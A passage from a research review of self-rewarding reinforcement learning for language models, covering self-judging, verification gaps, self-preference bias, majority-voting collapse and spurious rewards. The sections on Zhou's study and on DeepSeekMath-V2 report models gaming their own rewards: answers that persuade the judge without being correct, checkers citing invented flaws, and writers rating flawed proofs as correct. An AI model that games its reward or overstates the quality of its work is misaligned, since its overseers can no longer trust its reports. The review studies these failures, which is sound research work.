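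The table compares LaSeR with ordinary GRPO on known answers, with scores averaged over mathematics benchmarks. The checking score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 50 and a model that approved every solution would score 0.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, LaSeR without self-reward (%) | Accuracy, LaSeR (%) | Checking, GRPO | Checking, LaSeR |
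|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

When prompted to judge their own solutions, the GRPO models did no better than chance, so learning to solve problems hadn't taught them to check solutions. LaSeR made Qwen2.5-7B about as good at judging its own solutions as a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 80.0. Using the model's score for its own solutions as part of the reward helped much less, adding 0.1 to 1.6 points of accuracy in runs where known answers still provided most of the signal.

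Outside mathematics, the checking score reached only 65 to 70 in training. Including the self-reward there made the policy worse, so Yang, Liu and colleagues left it out. Using the score to weight votes among sampled answers still worked better than a plain majority vote. The researchers suspect that the model's weaker reasoning in other subjects limits how well it can judge answers, and that errors in the training labels, which came from a small model, also contributed.

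### Errors that pass the check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts and most of its answers are wrong. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on questions from GSM8K, which the model can normally solve. To lower its accuracy, Zhou turned off its thinking mode and had it return only a final answer and a brief reasoning trace in a fixed format.

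In each of two rounds, the model gave four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and DPO trained it to prefer answers it had approved over ones it had rejected. True accuracy was measured by exact match with the known answers, which were not used in training.

On the 1,319 test questions, the share of its own answers that the model judged correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy stayed near 0.20.

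An identity shows where such a gap comes from. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it approves) and FNR its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge approves a · (1 − FNR) of the answers correctly and (1 − a) · FPR wrongly. Subtracting the accuracy from that total gives

gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

Before training, a was 0.209, FPR 0.651 and FNR 0.036, which makes the gap 0.51, more than two-thirds of the final gap of 0.74. In the run with the most detailed results, training raised the false-positive rate to 90.6%. The judge then approved wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, which it approved 96.5% of the time, so its verdicts gave almost no signal for further learning.

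Training changed the answers, not just the judge. Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a sample of 128 questions. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and no more elaborate, with a clean layout and incorrect arithmetic. In a control run that rewarded exact matches with the known answers instead, the approval rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from using the model's verdicts as the reward, not from DPO.

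Other models also accepted the same errors. Gemma-3-12B's false-positive rate on the policy's answers rose from 0.76 to 0.92, Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.48 to 0.57, and the larger Qwen3-14B's from 0.57 to 0.77. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still passed in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou used this unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%.

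The identity also limits the gap to at most 1 − a, because FPR can't exceed 1, so a policy that is usually right has little room to inflate its score. When the policy could reason at length before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 on a related set of questions and the gap after training was only 0.086, but the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to approve, and the same judge would have been just as unreliable on harder questions.

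Inflation doesn't always occur at low accuracy either. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, accuracy was about 0.24 in all five runs, but the approval rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of them and didn't rise in the other two. The effect was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own answers strictly from the start.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject when uncertain, lowered its false-positive rate only to 0.719. Zhou then made the judge write its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The policy's answer was still visible in the prompt. On the same sample of 128 questions, the false-positive rate fell to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

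On the pen question, a judge that first commits to 24 rejects D because D's answer is 72, however fluent D's working is. A judge that misreads 4 dollars as the price of one pen commits to 72, so it approves D and rejects A. Committing to an answer first protects the judge against persuasion, but not against its own mistakes.

Zhou derives a bound from this. If the judge solves the problem independently, it approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 0.07. Under the earlier prompt, the false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times as high. The judge therefore can't have followed its instructions to solve the problem independently and then compare answers, and the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

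The comparison probably overstates how much of the improvement comes from the judge committing to its own answer. The ordinary judge had to give its score before its explanation and had only 256 tokens for both, so it had little room to reason. In the runs with Gemma as the policy, the judge that solved the problem itself had 2,048 tokens and could reason first. Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason before it scores. The advice for developers is much the same either way, since a judge needs to reason to reach an answer it can commit to.

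Zhou's training reward was a stricter version in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed, but training on the known answers had raised it by only 0.03, so the experiment was unlikely to show a large gain from any reward.

This version is very close to training on pseudo-labels. The judge's answer serves as the label, and the policy gets a reward for matching it, as in majority voting, except that the label comes from one careful attempt instead of many quick ones. This helped here because the model was right 93% of the time when it could reason and about 20% of the time in the restricted format. A policy that already reasons as carefully as its judge would gain much less.

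Committing to a solution before judging can do harm if the judge is a poor solver. In a test without training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and various judges picked the one they rated highest. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the share of its picks that it approved was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Making it commit to a solution first widened this gap to 64 points, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. With the larger Qwen3-8B as judge, the same change narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points.

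### Checking proofs

Committing to an answer does not work for proofs, because they have no final answer to compare and two correct proofs may have no steps in common. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to check proofs directly. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

To create training data for the checker, a DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, mostly from mathematics olympiads. Experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The checker was then trained by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score s, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for a prediction of s′.

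A checker can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Experts also scored the checker's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems in an analysis are real and justify its verdict. Multiplying the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the checker's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its proof scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the increase isn't independent evidence of improvement.

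The proof writer starts from the trained checker. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore also reward accurate self-assessment. The writer produces a proof, then an analysis of it with a score s′ of its own. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

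where s is the checker's score for the proof and m is the meta-verification score for the analysis. The table gives the highest reward available in each case, with m = 1.

| Checker's score | Writer's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model that wrote it grades it as failed, and 0 if the model grades it as correct. A high grade is rewarded only if the checker agrees, so the model's best strategy is to find and fix the flaws before finishing. Africa and Ting tested the opposite design, in which a high self-assigned grade was itself the reward.

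By the definition used here, the training signal is not a self-reward, because the score s comes from a checker trained on expert labels. In later rounds, as the proofs became harder to judge, Shao and colleagues relied less on people to label them. The checker analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier examined the analyses that reported problems. A proof received the lowest reported score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of those analyses, and a 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human annotation, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. The models that produced these labels had still learned what counts as a flaw from the experts' scores.

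Once trained, the model judges the proofs it writes. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of at least 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

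The proofs that passed all 64 self-checks were the ones the experts graded as fully solved, and on most of the other problems the model had found the real flaws in its own attempts.

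## How well models judge their own answers

DeepSeek used expert scores to train its proof writer to find flaws. Most self-judges get no such training, so the quality of a reward based on their verdicts depends on how well the model can already tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Several studies have measured this ability before training on the verdicts.

### The generation-verification gap

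A judge that approves everything is right as often as the writer is, so Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much the answers improve when the judge filters them. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that judges them, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average quality of the answers, which is accuracy when the questions have known solutions. The judge g gives each answer a score u_g, and the function w turns that score into a weight. The expression f[w(u_g)] is the distribution of the writer f after multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling. If w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, this reweighting is filtering. If w is exp(u_g/β), the resulting distribution is the KL-regularized optimum, and the gap is the accuracy that exact training on the judge's scores would add. For a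 self-judge, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 correct and 20 wrong. The accepted set is therefore 69% correct, compared with 50% for all answers, so the gap is 19 points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

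The relative gap is the gap on each question divided by the room for improvement on that question, averaged over questions. The table shows three levels of accuracy, each treated as a single question, with the same acceptance rates of 90% and 40%.

| Accuracy before filtering (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 11 |
| 50 | 69.2 | 19.2 | 38 |
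| 95 | 97.7 | 2.7 | 54 |

The absolute gap shrinks near perfect accuracy because little is left to gain. The relative gap keeps rising even though the judge's acceptance rates haven't changed, so a larger relative gap doesn't by itself show better judging. However, a stronger model's remaining errors tend to be harder to spot, so rejecting 60% of them would take a better judge.

### Gaps on mathematics, facts and puzzles

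Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released before 2025. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. They compared several kinds of judging prompt:

- multiple choice, which uses the probability of the word "Correct" as the score
- a written explanation followed by a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10
- a knockout tournament, in which the model compares answers two at a time.

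On GSM8K and MATH, the prompts with an explanation gave a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model. Multiple choice was less reliable and gave no gap for some models with up to 32 billion parameters. The next table shows the gaps, in points, for Qwen2 models. The last row includes only answers that passed all three tests.

| Judging prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
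| Multiple choice | 3.39 | 5.27 | 4.66 | 2.38 |
| Explained verdict | 0.21 | 1.26 | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| Explained score | 0.64 | 2.78 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| All three | 3.11 | 7.61 | 5.46 | 3.65 |

These gaps are modest, and probably slightly too high because the researchers used the best cutoff for each prompt. Combining prompts helped the three larger models, since different prompts often lead to different judgments of the same answer. The smallest model's gap of 3.39 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that models of this size have no positive gap with nearly all prompts.

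With some prompts, such as the explained score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Some of the rise in the relative gap may reflect better answers, as in the example with fixed acceptance rates. When Song and colleagues varied the writer and the judge separately, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it. A model that judges itself changes in both roles as it grows, so the two effects work against each other.

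Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge, showed almost no gap. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little to check its answer against.

Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, so Sudoku should give a large gap. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but it didn't improve the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku. Small models may be unable to do even a simple check they haven't seen before.

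They also trained Qwen1.5 models for several rounds on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K questions. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With multiple choice, which they tried on the 7B model, the gap was close to zero after one round. Zhou's later experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this pattern, since the reported acceptance rates imply a gap of about 7 points before training and about 1 point after two rounds.

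Training also reduced the diversity of the model's answers. Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Training raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k. The model answered more questions correctly on the first try, but it lost some correct answers that it had previously found only occasionally. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge rejects rare correct answers.

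Measuring the gap separately from training also exposed a false gain. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than filtering could explain because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. A before-and-after comparison would have counted this as self-improvement.

### Choosing one answer from several

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more negative conclusion. They had 14 models answer each question several times and then pick the best answer from the list. They compared each pick with a random answer from the same list. The tasks were GSM8K, the trivia test TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench conversations.

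By their count, 54 of 56 experiments showed no statistically significant improvement. The two exceptions, both on TriviaQA, were gains of 3.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Averaged over all models, choosing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K and by 1.0 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA decline is due to one model, LLaMA-2 7B, whose accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Without it, the average would be a gain of 0.2 points.

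Adding examples or explanations to the prompt made little difference for the LLaMA-2 chat models, so poor prompting doesn't obviously explain their results. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which were pretrained to fill in missing text instead of only continuing it, did better, gaining 5.8 and 4.2 points on TriviaQA. Their training data also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

The disagreement with Song and colleagues is smaller than it seems. The strongest models that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly gained about a point from choosing, whereas the larger Qwen2 models gained two to five points from filtering with a single prompt. Gains this small are hard to detect with one choice per question. For example, LLaMA-2 70B's rise from 44.0% to 46.2% on GSM8K wasn't statistically significant. Song and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over 128 answers per question.

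Picking a single winner is also harder than discarding some bad answers. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result doesn't contradict Self-Rewarding Language Models, which only needs the better answer in each preference pair to score higher. But they suggest that weak judging may explain why such training stops helping after a few rounds.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models could catch more obvious errors. They replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided wrong GSM8K answers by 100. The models were then much better at choosing among the answers. They could recognise absurd answers, but their own mistakes are harder to catch because they are usually plausible.

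### Models that already check their work

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of measurement in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models, including Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 family, on nine benchmarks. Each judge reasoned before giving a verdict. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers.

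Verifier gain resembles the gap but can be larger, because it pools the questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and accepts every answer to the first and none to the second. All accepted answers are correct, so the gain is 50 points, but resampling would never change either answer. These verdicts would also give GRPO no training signal. In experiments that resampled up to ten times, verifier gain correlated well with the real improvement, so it is still useful for comparing judges.

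Models gained least from judging their own answers, more from a judge in the same model family, and most from a judge in a different family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something. In the Qwen families, post-training for reasoning made models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from judging themselves.

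Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already corrected every error it can detect, a second check with the same abilities will mostly approve what remains. That would also explain why the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong answers, even if it has no bias toward its own work.

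These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that the gap grows with pretraining, because they measure an absolute gain and Song and colleagues found growth only in the relative gap. They also come largely from models with reasoning training, which the earlier study excluded. The finding of growth with pretraining therefore still applies only to older base models. For newer reasoning models, the best available evidence is that one more self-check adds little.

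The advantage of judges from other families may be partly an artefact, because when a strong model judges other families, most of the answers come from weaker writers, whose errors are easier to find. But both within and between families, judges also accepted more wrong answers when the writer's solutions resembled their own, measured by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

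The differences between tasks largely remained. Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logical puzzles than on general knowledge or science questions, although self-judging helped little on any task. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, which makes sense because the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a gap for facts, where Song and colleagues had found none. The researchers taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models read only paraphrases of each fact, then asked them either to supply the answer or to judge a proposed one.

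Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to supply them. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while judgment declined more slowly. After training on a changed fact, the models supplied the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. A model judging its own answers would therefore reward outdated answers as well as current ones.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve recall or overall judgment.

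If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong scores just as reliably, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, and a model presumably finds its own errors the most believable. Another of their tests supports this concern, since the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given chart position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

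The study shows that models can often recognise a fact they can't recall if someone else proposes the answer. It therefore doesn't overturn the result on Natural Questions. A self-reward can use this ability only when the correct answer is among the model's samples and the judge rejects the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the gap for a model's own samples, but their main results don't use it. That version also subtracts accuracy in answering from accuracy in judging, so a model that is right 20% of the time would have a gap of 60 points if it rejected every answer.

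### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own text over another model's. A judge may often choose its own answers because they are better rather than because it is biased, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But on questions they got wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer.

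Even a judge that votes for its own inferior answer over a better one may not be showing self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge anyone's solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own inferior answer, then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

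Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias on average, but this share varied widely. On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges favoured their own wrong answers slightly less than other models' wrong answers, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the Qwen2.5 models still showed a clear bias that grew with model size.

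| Qwen2.5 model | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |

The larger models made few mistakes, so the 72B figure comes from only 50 questions. Almost all the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) covers newer models. The researchers had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers measured bias as the share of these pairs in which the model chose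 its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs written entirely by other models in which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.23. The quality of a model's answers didn't predict its bias.

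Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer every time, while an arbitrary answer by another model would win half the time. The measured bias would be 0.5 even if the judge couldn't recognise its own text. The results may therefore combine a preference for the judge's own answers with a preference for features that those answers happen to have.

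To reduce the bias, they had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. The bias fell by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction in the other three was less than 20%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict was less effective and sometimes increased the bias. Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results from explanations, with larger biases in Qwen models. However, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference.

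### When self-preference distorts a reward

The two possible sources of the bias have different effects on a self-reward. An equal bonus for all of a policy's own answers cancels out when they are compared with each other, as general leniency does, but a bonus for familiar phrasing doesn't. Suppose a fair judge would give pen sample A, which is correct, a 4 and D, which is wrong, a 3. If the model adds two points only to D because it is written in the model's usual style, the wrong answer scores higher, and training would then make that style more common.

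An equal bonus can still do harm if the scale has a maximum. On a ten-point scale, two extra points turn scores of 8, 9 and 10 into the same 10, so the judge can no longer rank those answers. This problem is realistic because 10 was the most common score for every model whose score distribution Song and colleagues examined. Yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem, since a bonus can push both correct and wrong answers over the threshold. The bonus also matters when the judge compares a model's answers with text from elsewhere, such as human-written solutions.

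None of these self-preference studies tests whether a judge favors familiar phrasing among its own answers, which would require comparing its verdicts on its more typical and less typical samples. The closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' finding that a judge accepts more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble the judge's own. Yang and colleagues' prompt might also reduce a preference for familiar phrasing, but they tested it only on comparisons between a judge's answers and other models' answers.

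## The signals compared on the same models and data

Most of the experiments so far tested a signal with a model, dataset and settings that its developers had chosen, so we can't rank the signals from their results. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty beat entropy, while Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite. A fair comparison keeps the model, data and training method fixed and changes only the reward.

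### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared five rewards by using each to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight answers per problem, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 answers per problem.

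At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training with ground-truth answers, or better. Later, the majority-voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The other rewards also degraded, but in different ways.

| Reward | Effect of continued training |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the answer | Answers became very short |
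| Average log-probability per token | Answers filled up with repeated text |
| Negative token entropy | Answers filled up with repeated text |

The formulas explain the changes in length, as with log-probability and its per-token average. A vote depends only on the final answers, so it doesn't reward shorter or longer responses. Self-certainty is also a per-token average, and its formula doesn't explain why it didn't produce the repetition.

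He et al. also varied the training settings. When they split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, voting collapsed within 20 steps, because most of the updates used rewards computed from an earlier version of the policy. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Sampling more answers makes each vote more reliable, but it also caused an earlier collapse. Voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it did not collapse within one pass over the data. Even with the most stable combination of settings, voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes.

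They conclude from this that collapse is a basic limit of such rewards and that better engineering can only postpone it. The evidence is weaker for self-certainty, which neither collapsed nor improved much when they changed the number of answers. A reward that barely changes the model will look stable without being very useful.

### Single problems and small datasets

To see what training does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems from MATH500, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability per token. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to correct on two problems and from correct to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its existing answer, whether right or wrong.

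They then trained on six problems whose highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, again one at a time. Two problems outside this set still went from wrong to correct, but the researchers already knew that these two responded well to sharpening, because both had become correct in the first experiment. The test left out the problem that had gone from correct to wrong, so it can't show whether such training helps on average.

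Dataset size had a clearer effect. With majority voting as the reward, He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The 32- and 512-problem results held in all three repeats. The 32-problem run used each problem 600 times and the largest run used each about once, so repetition can't be the cause of the collapse.

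In training on 32 problems, the voting reward quickly approached 1, meaning nearly all samples for each problem agreed. Problems with such agreement then stop changing the policy, as Shafayat et al. had suggested. He et al. add that learning a few answers changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the initial model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

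This makes small sets suitable for test-time training, as in TTRL. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 AMC problems, both the voting reward and the true accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. Large-scale training keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, so it never reaches the agreement that protects a small run. Splitting a large dataset into small portions probably wouldn't help, since the changes to the model would still add up.

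Stability also doesn't mean that the labels are right. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the base model's vote was wrong and the winning answer had more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, the vote was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. The gain can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems, so it's unclear how much information a reward needs to contain.

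### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. The table gives their reported gains on MATH500.

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | 29.1 |
| Majority voting | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
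| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Majority voting looks nearly as good as ground truth here, but random rewards produced almost four-fifths of majority voting's gain. The same model showed some of the largest improvements in Zuo and colleagues' majority-voting experiments.

*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each token's probability can move during training on one batch. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but it can rise all the way to 1, because the upper limit would be 1.08. A rare token with probability 0.01 must stay between 0.008 and 0.012. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so clipping favors whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python-like code that it doesn't run, and its answers tend to be better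 when it does. Training on spurious rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (an open model family) often gained nothing from the same rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had seen the test during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem's text, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated calculation problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but training with random rewards was unstable.

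A third view is that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that strong models improve regardless of their family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which studies clipping and random rewards, argues that its training problems are uncontaminated because they don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This check can't rule out copies elsewhere on the web, and it doesn't cover test questions.

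However, recall of training problems can't explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, which contained no problem to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning came before the tokens. According to the paper, the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

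Whichever explanation is right, improvement over the untrained model is poor evidence that a self-reward works. The self-reward should be compared with random rewards, using the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. *Spurious Rewards* recommends this control, along with tests on several model families. Comparison with a format reward shows how much of the gain comes from giving readable answers. The test questions should be newer than the model or freshly generated, since most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025. Rewards based on agreement should also be compared with the original model's majority vote. Because accuracy tends to rise before it falls, researchers should report the whole curve or choose when to stop without looking at the test results.

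### Other models and subjects

How long voting lasts before it collapses also depends on the model. He et al. found that Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout, although confidence rewards had made the same model worse at code. Greater size didn't help, as Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version, and an 8B model derived from Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B counterpart.

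He and colleagues used these differences to test the base model. They defined the model collapse step as the first step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards match the ground-truth rewards. This happens when nearly all samples agree on wrong answers, so it comes late in the collapse, after accuracy has already fallen. Among seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ground-truth training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. With deliberately unstable settings, measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than ground-truth training of all seven models.

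The relationship is plausible, because both kinds of training depend on the model already producing correct answers fairly often. But the seven collapse steps, measured with the unstable settings, fall into two widely separated groups (14, 19 and 22, then 112, 128, 172 and 195), so the test may identify poor candidates without ranking the good ones reliably. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no labels, although their definition of collapse compares the voting rewards with the true ones. A developer without labels would need another sign of collapse, perhaps the voting reward approaching 1.

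In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to science and graph puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on 1,024 problems, with majority voting, self-certainty or ground truth as the reward. They chose problems that the model had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, so even the runs without ground-truth rewards used known answers to select the data.

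Voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its policy converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, although it was one of the two most stable rewards in He and colleagues' comparison.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain why voting failed. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer, the kind of mistake a vote makes. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of these fixed labels wrong, while Llama got worse at 50%. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on fixed labels is more stable than repeated voting.

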